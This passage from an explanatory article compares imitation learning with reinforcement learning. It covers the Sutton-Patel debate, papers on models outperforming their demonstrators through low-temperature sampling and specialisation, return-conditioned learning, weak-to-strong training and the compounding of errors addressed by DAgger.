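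But Christiano thinks the loss does not settle whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what people would write, or *by* predicting it. He proposes comparing two prompts. One has the model predict the outcome of a news story directly, and the other has it predict a person's step-by-step reasoning about that outcome. If the second gives better answers, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying reasoning steps that help it for the same reason they help people.

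In 2023 Christiano thought that copying human reasoning and predicting without it were each better in some ways. Models have, for example, picked up a feel for news stories that people lack. He expected copying human reasoning to be more useful for most economically important tasks. He agreed that a model close to perfect prediction would have little need to copy anyone's steps, but he expected AI to transform the world well before models got that far.

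## The reinforcement-learning critique that copying supplies no goal and no feedback

Richard Sutton doubts that predicting text better leads to intelligence, even if Yudkowsky is right that there is always room to improve. Sutton invented several of the main techniques of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award. He set out his objections in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a language model learns from examples of what a person did in a given situation. Nothing marks the person's action as good or bad, so the model can only learn to copy it.

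Sutton's alternative is learning from experience. An agent acts, observes what follows, receives a reward and adjusts its actions to get more reward, and it never stops doing this. Feedback can arrive before a task ends. A chess program, for instance, can learn to estimate its chance of winning from any position. If it captures a piece and the estimate rises from 50% to 60%, that rise immediately reinforces the capture. This is called temporal difference learning, and Sutton thinks it also explains how someone can spend ten years building a company. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy finds this explanation unconvincing and suspects that people pursue such distant goals by some means other than RL.

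Sutton and David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, made the case for learning from experience in a 2025 paper, "Welcome to the Era of Experience". According to Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), the paper describes a shift from AI systems that learn only from human data to systems that learn from their own interactions. By July 2026 Sutton had a new company, Oak Lab. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed are aiming for a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

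### Predicting what people say and predicting what happens

Sutton told Patel that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel objected that a model can predict how a user will respond if you ask it to. Sutton didn't count this, because the model isn't surprised if the user does something else, and doesn't change as a result. Patel then asked whether next-token prediction meets that standard, since the model makes a prediction and updates on the surprise. Sutton said it doesn't, because the next token is what the model should say, not the world's response to what it said.

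Sutton and Patel are describing different periods, one during training and the other after release. During training, the model predicts a token, gets the real one and adjusts. If the text is a tide table or a report of an experiment, the token also records something that happened in the world. After release, the tokens are the model's own actions, and its parameters stay the same however the user responds. Sutton's complaint about surprise is therefore right only after release. He doesn't keep the two periods apart either. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token was a goal, Sutton answered that tokens "come at you" and that predicting them doesn't influence them, which makes them events rather than actions.

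A better argument for Sutton's side is that records of what happened can mislead a system about what would happen if it intervened. Suppose doctors give an effective drug mainly to their sickest patients. In the hospital's records, patients who took the drug die more often, and a good predictor of those records will learn this. A system that concluded the drug kills people and withheld it would do harm. An agent that chose treatments at random and watched the results would find out what the drug does. But text also contains the results of randomised trials, so a language model can learn about many interventions without making any.

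Patel returned to the subject the following month in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He argued that language models have clearly developed a deep representation of the world, because such a representation helps them predict text. Anyone who denies that this is a world model because the language model never acted in the world is defining the term by how a world model is built rather than by what it can do.

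Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts much of Sutton's description but explains why copying has worked so well. In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), he suggests that language models may get their abilities by observing the human mind and copying its function, rather than by learning about the world as people do. This would explain why models trained to predict video have learned less. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine gave Patel the example of a camera pointed out of a window, which records clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A system that tries to predict everything in the scene could put endless effort into the ice particles in the clouds and never get to the pedestrians, whereas text contains what its writers have already picked out as important to them.

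On Levine's account, then, language models copied those representations without acquiring the method people used to learn them. That should matter most in areas nobody has written about yet. Patel, putting Sutton's case as strongly as he could, wrote that a language model trained on the data of 1900 couldn't come up with relativity. Someone could test this, but there is far less text from before 1900 than from the web, so a failure might only show that the model had too little data.

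### Whether next-token prediction is a goal

Sutton uses the definition of John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Without a goal, he says, no choice of what to say is more right than any other. He rejects next-token prediction as a goal because it doesn't change the world.

Patel later replied that imitation learning is just RL with very short episodes, each one token long. The model guesses the next token and receives a reward in proportion to how well it predicted the true one.

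This is nearly right as mathematics, and the difference is instructive. Suppose that the model picks a token at random according to its probabilities, and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the author's token x and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected reward is then p(x), the probability it gave to x. RL and next-token training both adjust the parameters along a gradient, which is the direction that raises the objective fastest:

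RL with one-token episodes: ∇p(x) = p(x) ∇log p(x)

Next-token training: ∇log p(x)

For a single example, RL and next-token training update the model in the same direction, but the RL step is only p(x) times as large. The untrained model in the "quick brown fox" example gives "jumps" a probability of 1/32,000. Under RL, it would need about 32,000 attempts to produce "jumps" by chance and get any reward, whereas next-token training supplies the answer.

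The two methods also end up in different places. In the 70–30 "Canberra" example, a model that says "Canberra" with probability P has an expected reward of

0.7P + 0.3(1 − P) = 0.3 + 0.4P

The expected reward is highest when P is 1, so RL would teach the model always to give the more common answer. The log loss, however, is lowest when P is 0.7. The two objectives are identical only if the reward is log p(x), which scores the model's whole forecast regardless of which token the model picked.

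Patel's comparison doesn't answer Sutton's critique. During pretraining, the text continues with the author's token whatever the model guessed. A one-token episode can have a reward, but the guess doesn't affect anything that comes later, and Sutton uses "goal" to mean effects of that kind.

Levine argues that goals matter to learning because a learner with a goal knows what to look for. If you watched recordings of sport for a year and only then heard that you had to play tennis, you would have wasted most of the year. He hopes that robots with a job to do will learn more from video for the same reason. Text suffers less from this problem if Levine is right that writers have already selected what to include.

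### Whether a copy is a good place to start

Most developers would accept that imitation isn't enough and say that RL comes afterwards. In the interview, Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a good prior, meaning a reasonable set of initial beliefs, which lets it get some answers right and learn from those. Sutton disagreed. He said that a prior has to be about what is true, and that nothing in the language model framework defines the right thing to say, so there is nothing for the prior to be about.

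This doesn't follow, because the reward that developers add later can define the right answer, and a model's initial tendencies can be better or worse by that standard even though nobody applied it during pretraining. In his follow-up, Patel asks the practical question, whether imitation helps models learn from ground truth, and answers that it obviously does. Models trained with RL had by then won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written entire working applications, and he thinks RL could not have produced those results from scratch.

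A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the right answer to a problem is five tokens long. A model that picks each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 would need about 3 × 10²² attempts, on average, to get its first reward. If pretraining has raised the chance of a right answer to 1%, the model would need about 100.

Sutton's other argument against starting with imitation is historical. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" observes that general methods that use ever more computation have repeatedly overtaken methods that build in human knowledge. People often cite it in support of larger language models, but Sutton told Patel that these models also contain a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. He conceded that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but said that in practice it always has been,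 and speculated that researchers become psychologically attached to it. His objection is therefore a forecast about the field, which is a weaker claim than that a prior is impossible.

AlphaGo learned first from human games of Go, while its successor AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself and was stronger. Sutton concludes that the human games were a handicap. Patel replies that AlphaGo was superhuman too, so the human games didn't prevent superhuman play. He borrows the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuel, which will run out but which civilisation needed to get from water wheels to solar panels. Patel still expects a method that uses no human knowledge to win eventually.

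Karpathy doubts that Go is much of a guide, because it is a simple, closed game and "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe". A program can easily play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who won. No simulator can provide the same practice and feedback for running a hospital. He still takes the criticism seriously. People wrote the pretraining text and chose the fine-tuning answers, and engineers tune the mix of RL tasks, so human influence enters at every stage.

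### Animals and children

Sutton also argues from how infants and animals learn. *Experience beats knowledge* (NUS News, 2025) reports that in June 2025 he showed an audience in Singapore a video of an infant crawling around a play area and examining toys, to illustrate how people generate knowledge through experience. He told Patel that supervised learning doesn't happen in animals, that psychologists recognise no basic learning process called imitation, and that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

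Karpathy replies that a squirrel doesn't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do if it moved its muscles at random, as an untrained RL policy would. Evolution produced most of this ability, and the animal's DNA encodes it. AI developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on a huge number of web pages, and Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". He says developers are making ghosts rather than animals, because the models are imperfect replicas assembled from human documents.

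Patel offered human culture as a counterexample. He described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on skills such as hunting seals in the Arctic, which takes many steps that no individual could work out alone, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial-and-error learning.

The claim that imitation isn't a basic process is too strong as a statement about psychology. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, using some steps that did nothing. When the box was transparent, so that the useless steps were obvious, the chimpanzees tended to leave them out, but the children copied them anyway. Sutton's claim has better support for the youngest infants, whom he specifically asked Patel about. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106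 babies repeatedly in their first nine weeks and reported in 2016 that the babies did not imitate gestures such as sticking out the tongue. Earlier studies had found that newborns do imitate, and researchers still disagree about it.

The children with the puzzle box saw what someone else's hands did and had to work out how to move their own, so they weren't doing behaviour cloning. ALVINN, by contrast, received the action it had to produce, the driver's steering direction. Karpathy says that animals watch demonstrations, but nobody operates their muscles for them during training. He thinks the closest equivalent for a language model is to put a worked example in the prompt, set a similar problem and reward a correct answer, which is RL. Sutton similarly says that an infant may want to reproduce a sound, but no one supplies the mouth movements. A language model doesn't have to work out the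 action, because the token it reads is the same thing as the token it has to write.

Sutton is therefore right that children don't learn the way language models do in pretraining, but it doesn't follow that pretraining is a poor method for machines. Patel and Karpathy both compare the difference to that between planes and birds.

### Learning after release

Some of Sutton's criticism has little to do with imitation. An ordinary language model's parameters stop changing when training ends, so it learns nothing permanent from the people it works with. Sutton says the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. A new employee becomes useful by learning how a particular client and company work, which no amount of text about average clients can replace.

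A model trained entirely by RL would have the same problem if its developers froze its weights, and a pure imitator could go on learning if they kept training it on new demonstrations. Patel and Karpathy both point out that models already adapt to what is in their prompt. Karpathy adds that many agents now keep notes in files that they reread later. Patel suggests that RL could also teach a model when to fine-tune itself on what it has observed, though he doesn't know how well this would work.

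One obstacle is that training a network on new material often damages what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Networks also tend to become less able to learn as training continues. Sutton's group addresses this with continual backpropagation, which occasionally resets a little-used unit to small random values.

### New or good, but not both

In June 2026 Sutton gave a more careful version of his case in a recorded speech, *AI Creativity and Discovery*. It starts from an old joke about a referee who calls a paper both novel and good, but adds that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. Sutton applies this to all generative AI that learns only from examples. He says its output is good when it follows the data and new when it follows the random choices made during sampling, but never both. This doesn't matter for summarising a document,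 but it does for science. Discovery requires trying many things, evaluating the results and keeping the best, and supervised learning gives a model no way to evaluate what it generates.

The claim that output is never both new and good is wrong if taken literally. Levine mentioned to Patel that a language model can write a recipe in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which dictionaries use to show how single words are pronounced. The model has almost certainly never seen such a recipe and writes it by combining two things it has learned. Adding two random 20-digit numbers is a clearer example, since the sum is very unlikely to be in the data and is either right or wrong. Sutton could reply that neither is a discovery. He also says that the internet is too big for anyone to know how close an output is to its sources. That makes his claim hard to test, because anyone can attribute a good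 answer to a source that nobody has found.

Sutton's argument about evaluation is more persuasive. Suppose a model trained only by imitation writes a correct proof of some theorem once in every 1,000 attempts. After 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. A program that checks proofs can pick out any correct ones. Without a checker, the user has 5,000 attempted proofs, about five of them correct, and no easy way to tell which. The same generator therefore leads to a discovery only when its output is checked. Sutton accepts that the evaluation can come from outside the model, as when someone generates several pictures and keeps the best.

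His claim that a pretrained model can't evaluate anything goes too far, though. Its data includes book reviews, marked homework and corrections to published proofs, so it can copy people's judgements as well as their work. In the interview, Patel described models that detect a mistaken approach to a mathematics problem and abandon it. Copied judgements include people's errors and can't replace a proof checker, but they can still be better than chance.

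Sutton makes exceptions that narrow the claim considerably. He lists systems that have found things both new and good, including AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaFold (which predicts protein shapes), AlphaProof (which writes checkable mathematical proofs) and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. He grants that some language models have additions that take them beyond supervised learning, and says the limitation applies to the extent that they still depend on supervised learning. He had already made an exception for mathematics in 2025, telling Patel that a system looking for a proof can have a goal.

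Claude Code is an awkward exception for Sutton, who said that language models start in the wrong place, because it runs on a language model that began with pretraining on human text. If it can discover things, starting with imitation doesn't prevent discovery. AlphaFold raises a different problem, because it learned mainly by supervised learning from protein structures laboratories had already measured, yet it predicts structures nobody had measured. Its examples came from nature rather than human behaviour, so it is compatible with a limit on copying people, but it conflicts with Sutton's broader claim that learning from examples can't lead to discovery.

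The part of the critique that still holds is that imitating people, with no evaluation during or after training, won't produce a stream of discoveries. AI's mathematical discoveries of 2026 don't contradict this, because the models that made them were also trained with reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* notes that it remains unclear how far systems with built-in evaluation can go beyond programming, games and other tasks whose results are easy to test.

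### Which disagreements are about facts

Several of these disputes are empirical, and better evidence could settle them.

| Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Does starting from human text eventually hold a system back? | Systems with and without pretraining, given equal computation, on tasks less tidy than Go |
| Can a model learn about the world beyond what its authors knew? | Models trained only on text from before a discovery |
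| Can notes, prompts and occasional fine-tuning replace continual learning? | Long-term performance in a real job |
| How much do infants learn by copying? | Studies that separate copying from trial and error |
| Does discovery need a clear objective? | Results in fields where no program can check the answer |

Other disputes concern the meaning of "intelligence" and related terms. Patel and Sutton agree about what happens in next-token training but disagree about whether to call it having a goal. They also use "world model" differently, since Sutton reserves the term for something that predicts the consequences of actions and learns from being wrong. A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* thought the two had talked past each other because Patel's standard example of intelligence was science and engineering, while Sutton's was a human infant. Sutton said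 that what people have in common with animals is more interesting than what sets them apart, and Patel answered that no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors. As Sutton applies McCarthy's definition, a model trained only to predict text isn't intelligent however well it writes, so no test score could prove him wrong.

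## Can a model outperform the people it was trained to copy?

Test scores can show whether a model does a task better than the people it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as transcending its demonstrators if its average score is higher than the best demonstrator's. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a model that copies its demonstrators perfectly can't transcend them, and then shows how sampling at a low temperature avoids this limit.

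### Why a perfect copy is only average

Suppose that k demonstrators answer the same questions equally often. Write fᵢ(y | x) for the probability that demonstrator i gives answer y to question x, and r(x, y) for the score of that answer. A model that copies the pooled answers perfectly gives each answer the average of the demonstrators' probabilities:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

To get a demonstrator's expected score R(fᵢ), multiply the score of each answer by its probability, add up the results and average over the questions. This calculation is linear in the probabilities, so averaging the probabilities averages the scores:

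R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

The last step holds because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. If three demonstrators are right 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, the model is right 50% of the time. An "answer" can be a single token or a whole essay.

The proof assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent any pattern of answers, and sampling at temperature 1. It also assumes that every demonstrator answers each question equally often, which is stricter than necessary. If one demonstrator supplied half the answers to every question, the model's score would be a weighted average of the demonstrators' scores, which still couldn't exceed the best of them. The argument no longer holds when the shares differ from question to question, because the model can then imitate the lawyer on legal questions and the doctor on medical ones.

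### Taking the likeliest answer

Suppose chess players choose the right move 60% of the time in some position and spread their errors evenly over four other moves. A model that has learned these frequencies exactly will also choose the right move 60% of the time if it samples at temperature 1. If it always takes the most likely move, it will be right every time, because each wrong move has a probability of only 10%.

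A low temperature therefore works like a vote among the demonstrators, and the most popular move can be wrong. If 60% of the players make the same mistake, a model that picks the most likely move will always make it.

| How the players choose | Right at temperature 1 | Right at 0.5 | Right near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right, four errors at 10% each | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 30% right, four errors at 17.5% each | 30% | 42% | 100% |
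| 40% right, one error at 60% | 40% | 31% | 0% |

The right move wins if it gets more votes than any other move, which can happen even if every player usually gets it wrong. Suppose two players each find the right move 40% of the time and otherwise make a favourite mistake, which is different for each player. In the pooled data, the right move has 40% of the votes and each mistake has 30%.

The vote can also work with only one person. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can beat a single demonstrator who usually gives the best answer but sometimes picks one at random. The model in effect plays as that person would without the lapses.

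A language model takes this vote one token at a time, which creates a problem that the chess example doesn't show. Suppose 60% of authors answer a question correctly, half of them beginning with "First" and half with "Let", while the 40% who get it wrong all begin with "Since". The most likely opening is "Since", so a model near temperature zero starts the way the mistaken authors do. Sampling many complete answers and choosing the most common final result would avoid this.

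### Chess players rated below 1000

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess. One model learned only from players rated below 1000, another from players below 1300 and a third from players below 1500. The models read each game as a string of characters and were given no rules, player ratings or picture of the board. They then played 300 games each against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

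At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They outperformed the players in their training data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated below 1500 did not outperform those players at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from a minority of positions. The team took 100 games that the below-1000 model had played at a temperature of 0.001 and compared its moves with those it would have sampled at temperature 1. The low temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions. This fits the way weak players play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, choosing the most likely move removes most of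 the blunders.

Zhang and colleagues think that the third model failed because its data was less diverse. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes extra random errors, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes them. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players' moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose. But most positions after about the sixteenth move occur only once, so this comparison leaves out much of the middle of the game.

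Another possible explanation is that a network of this size, playing without sight of the board, can't learn to play better than about 1500. That would also explain why two models stopped at about that level and the third didn't get past it. Training larger models on the same games would help distinguish between the two explanations.

The team also found that several language models scored higher on a reading test at lower temperatures. They stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

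### Specialists, and facts that nobody put together

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) calls this voting effect *skill denoising* and describes two other ways a model can outperform its demonstrators. In *skill selection*, the model follows different demonstrators on different subjects. In *skill generalisation*, it combines what several of them know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. To test all three, the researchers invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts, and used simulated experts to write about it.

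In the denoising experiment, each expert believed the truth about a fifth of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but stayed close to the experts' 20% at temperature 1. Temperature zero helped because about 20 experts agreed on each true answer, while the other 80 held many different false beliefs.

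Skill selection can work even at temperature 1. Suppose that a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 10% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 50%. If they write equally often about both fields, a model that perfectly copies their combined text also scores 50%. But if each writes 90% of the text in their own field, the model scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

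For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model at temperature 1 can beat both only if

average of [score of a − score of b] × [share of text by a − share of text by b] > 0

where the average is over the test questions. In other words, the experts have to write more about what they know better. This is necessary but not sufficient. If a is better than b at everything and also writes more about everything, the condition holds, but b's contributions still pull the copy below a.

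In the simulation, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain areas. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it rose as the experts kept more strictly to what they knew. But the experts' false beliefs were random and independent, so voting may have helped too, and the simulation doesn't cleanly test selection. Real non-experts often share the same misconception, in which case the model's accuracy depends on the experts writing more about the subject than everyone else does.

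Skill generalisation proved harder. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on separate facts and on 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. They then tested it on two-step questions that no single expert could answer. A typical example was which award the screenwriter of a certain film had received, when one expert knew who wrote the film and another knew about the award. The model scored 34% on these questions, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Rewording the separate facts in several ways raised its score to 37%.

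When the team trained the model to name the screenwriter before the award, its score rose to over 60%. Writing out the intermediate step splits the question into two easier ones, each of which some expert could answer, so the model needs only skill selection.

The paper attributes generalisation to networks' bias towards simple solutions. A model could memorise every two-step answer in its training data, or it could store the single facts and learn one rule for combining them. The second solution is simpler once the two-step examples outnumber the facts by enough to offset the rule's fixed size. The experiment had 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, so the model should learn the rule unless it takes up more space than about 25,000 facts. The 34% accuracy suggests that, in practice, training finds the simpler solution only some of the time.

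Some demonstrators are limited by speed rather than knowledge. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) points out that an algorithm may be too slow for large problems, while a network trained on its solutions to small problems can handle much larger ones.

Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out *skill discovery*. They don't define the term, but it presumably means acquiring a skill that no demonstrator had and that no combination of their knowledge would supply. Such skills might come from text that records experiments, as in Yudkowsky's examples, or from reinforcement learning.

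### Asking for a stronger player

A model trained on games by players of all levels can learn how play varies with skill if the training data includes ratings. A user can then ask it to play like someone near the top. Current chess models take the player's rating as an input alongside the position. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which is the best of these models at predicting human moves and gets 57.1% of them right.

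In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested how strong a model becomes when its user asks for an expert. Their model, Allie, was trained on 91 million fast games. When they set it to play at a rating of 2500, roughly grandmaster level, and had it always take its most likely move, it performed at about 2260 against people rated 2500. When it instead sampled moves at temperature 1, with its rating set to match its opponent's, it performed at about 2136.

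Allie reached 2528 when the team added a search through possible future moves. The search used Allie's estimates of who was winning, which it had learned from the results of human games, and ran longer on positions where Allie predicted a person would think longer. Copying moves had evidently not captured all of a strong player's skill, but what Allie learned from people was enough to match them once it could search ahead.

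A model asked instead to imitate a weaker player can have a lot of ability that it doesn't display. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, an earlier model that also takes a rating as input. They chose positions where it blundered at low rating settings and found the best move at high ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, with almost no difference between rating settings.

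The team next retrained only the network's final layer, which turns its internal activity into a choice of move. At the lowest settings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. The model therefore already had the information needed for most of the better moves when it was playing like a beginner, so a copy's level of play can be a poor measure of what it has learned. The result doesn't show that Maia-2 could beat the best players in its data, because the retraining used moves that the model already chose at its highest setting.

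### Asking for a good result

A user can ask a model for a successful outcome instead of a skilled demonstrator. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a model on recordings labelled at each step with the return, the total reward from that step to the end. To use the model, they specified a high return and had the model predict the next action in a recording with that return. After each step, they subtracted the reward just received from the target.

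In one demonstration, the training data consisted entirely of random walks on a small network of points. When asked for the highest possible return, the model found the shortest paths, although none of the walks had been aimed at finding them. It scored about twice as high as ordinary behaviour cloning on the Atari game Breakout, but slightly lower on Qbert.

The method is still copying, with some recordings counting for more than others. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the ideal result as

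p(action | state, return) = p(action | state) × p(return | state, action) / p(return | state)

The model starts from how often the demonstrators chose an action and adjusts for how often that action led to the requested return. In the earlier example of asking for a chess game that White wins, the formula gives the strong move a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6, or two-thirds.

This adjustment can't tell skill from luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give the example of a game with three choices, which the players in the data pick equally often. One choice always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third is a gamble that never pays exactly 1. Among the recordings that ended with a payment of 1, two-thirds show the safe choice and one-third the gamble. A model that copies them earns on average

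(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

although it could have had 1 every time. More data wouldn't help, because the lucky gamblers would still make up a third of the successes. In general, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, asking for a high return favours actions with a good best case over actions with a good average.

Luck also affects the outcomes of much of what people write about. A model asked for the business plan of a company that became hugely successful may copy reckless plans that happened to work. In chess, an opponent's mistakes are luck too, so asking for a win would also favour unsound traps that weak players fell into. Paster and colleagues reduced this problem by grouping recordings by the players' behaviour and asking for behaviour from a group with a high average result. In Connect Four against a partly random opponent, this raised the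 average result from 0.80 to 0.99, where 1 is the maximum.

Users also can't get better performance than anyone achieved just by asking for it. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance follows the requested return up to about the best in the data, then drops sharply for higher requests. Millidge's prompt for a textbook from 2050 has the same weakness. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe outcome conditioning as a way to beat the best recording, but the random-walk example seems to be a favourable case.

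Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far the average result can fall below the request:

shortfall ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here ε is the chance at each step that something unexpected happens, α is the share of recordings that achieve the requested return, and H is the number of steps in the task. The reward for each step lies between 0 and 1. In a fully predictable world, ε is zero, so the model achieves the requested return, provided that some recordings did. With even a little randomness, the guarantee weakens when few recordings achieve that return or the task is long.

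Excellent recordings can be extremely rare even when every good decision appears somewhere in the data. Suppose one hiker walks from A to B in two hours, then takes ten more to reach C. Another takes ten hours from D to B, then two from B to C. Together, the two fast halves make a four-hour route from A to C, but neither hiker walked it. A model asked to match the best recorded time from A to C, which is 12 hours, will copy the first hiker at B and take ten more hours to reach C.

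Ordinary RL methods for recorded data solve this by computing the best result from each place separately, which shows that C is only two hours from B. Researchers call this stitching, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues find that outcome conditioning can't do it in general, even with unlimited data. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) gives an example where outcome conditioning fails even though the world is fully predictable and the data includes every possible action in every state.

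### Learning from a weaker model

The demonstrator can also be a model less capable than the learner. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. They hoped the stronger models would surpass their teachers, and called this weak-to-strong generalisation. According to *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), the students in this early work did surpass their teachers but did not match students trained on correct answers.

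A student model can outperform its teacher without contradicting the theorem about perfect copies, because the student is an imperfect copy. It has abilities from its own pretraining, and a short period of fine-tuning can teach it what the task is without teaching it every error the teacher makes. If the student were trained on unlimited answers from the teacher and fit them perfectly, it would be exactly as good as the teacher when sampled at temperature 1.

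Uzunoğlu and colleagues improved the method by filtering the teacher's answers. They trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether an answer was right, and kept only the answers it rated most reliable. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over five multiple-choice tests.

| | OLMo 2 student, 13 billion parameters | Qwen3 student, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
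| Teacher | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Student before this training | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Trained on randomly chosen teacher answers | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| Trained on the most trusted teacher answers | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| Trained on correct answers | 81.2 | 87.0 |

Both students were far better than their teachers before they were trained on any answers, so the fact that they beat their teachers shows little. More interestingly, they learned almost as much from the trusted answers as from correct ones. About 98% of the trusted answers in these tests were right, so the students were mostly copying a weak model's correct answers. The method also still needs some human supervision, because the network that judges the answers has to learn from questions with known answers, though these can come from a different test.

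A stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels doesn't always outperform it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes classifiers used to select text to remove from pretraining data. A larger classifier outperformed the weaker one that labelled its training data when the labels were for individual tokens, but consistently did worse when they were for whole documents.

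## Do small errors grow over a long output?

A clone can also do worse than the people it copies, especially on long tasks. ALVINN's recordings rarely showed the view from the edge of the road, so a steering error could lead to a view it hadn't learned to handle, making another error more likely. The same can happen when a language model writes a sentence that no author would have written and then continues from it.

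### The classical result

In 2010 the robotics researchers Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much a clone could lose in this way. Suppose a task has H steps, each worth up to one point, and the clone chooses a different action from the demonstrator a fraction e of the time in situations the demonstrator gets into. They proved that the clone's total score can fall short of the demonstrator's by an amount of order H²e.

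One H comes from the number of chances to slip, and the other from the number of later steps that a slip can spoil. In the worst case, the clone never scores again after its first slip. A slip at the first step costs H points, a slip at the second costs H − 1, and so on, so the expected loss is at most

e × [H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = e × H(H + 1)/2

For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, H²e is 10 points out of 100. The sum gives 5.05 points, and the exact worst-case loss is slightly lower, at 4.9, because a clone can make its first mistake only once. Doubling the length of the task raises the worst-case loss to 18.8 points, almost four times as much.

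This is only an upper limit, and in many tasks errors do less damage. For example, a driver who clips the kerb usually stays on the road. But Foster and colleagues point out that the loss can grow with the square of the horizon even in a task with just three states, so nobody can prove a tighter limit from the error rate alone.

### Asking about the learner's own situations

In 2011 Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, published a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

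1. Train a clone on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Let the clone do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain the clone and repeat from step 2.

In the driving example, the clone would drift towards the edge of the road, and the driver would then supply the correct steering for that view. Researchers call this online imitation, whereas ordinary behaviour cloning is offline because it uses a fixed set of recordings.

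DAgger's guarantee depends on μ, the most loss a single mistake can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The total loss is then of order μHe, where e is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. The table compares the cases for an error rate of 0.001.

| Case | Loss over 100 steps | Loss over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Each slip costs one point | 0.1 | 0.2 |
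| DAgger, when a slip costs the demonstrator five points | 0.5 | 1 |
| Clone that never scores again after a slip | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| Classical limit for cloning, H²e | 10 | 40 |

If one wrong action sends the van over a cliff, μ is as large as H, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

DAgger also needs a demonstrator who is available to answer questions. Pomerleau's shifted camera images were a substitute for one. No one can make such a substitute for pretraining, because the people who wrote the web pages aren't there to say how they would continue a paragraph that a model has half written.

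### LeCun's argument about language models

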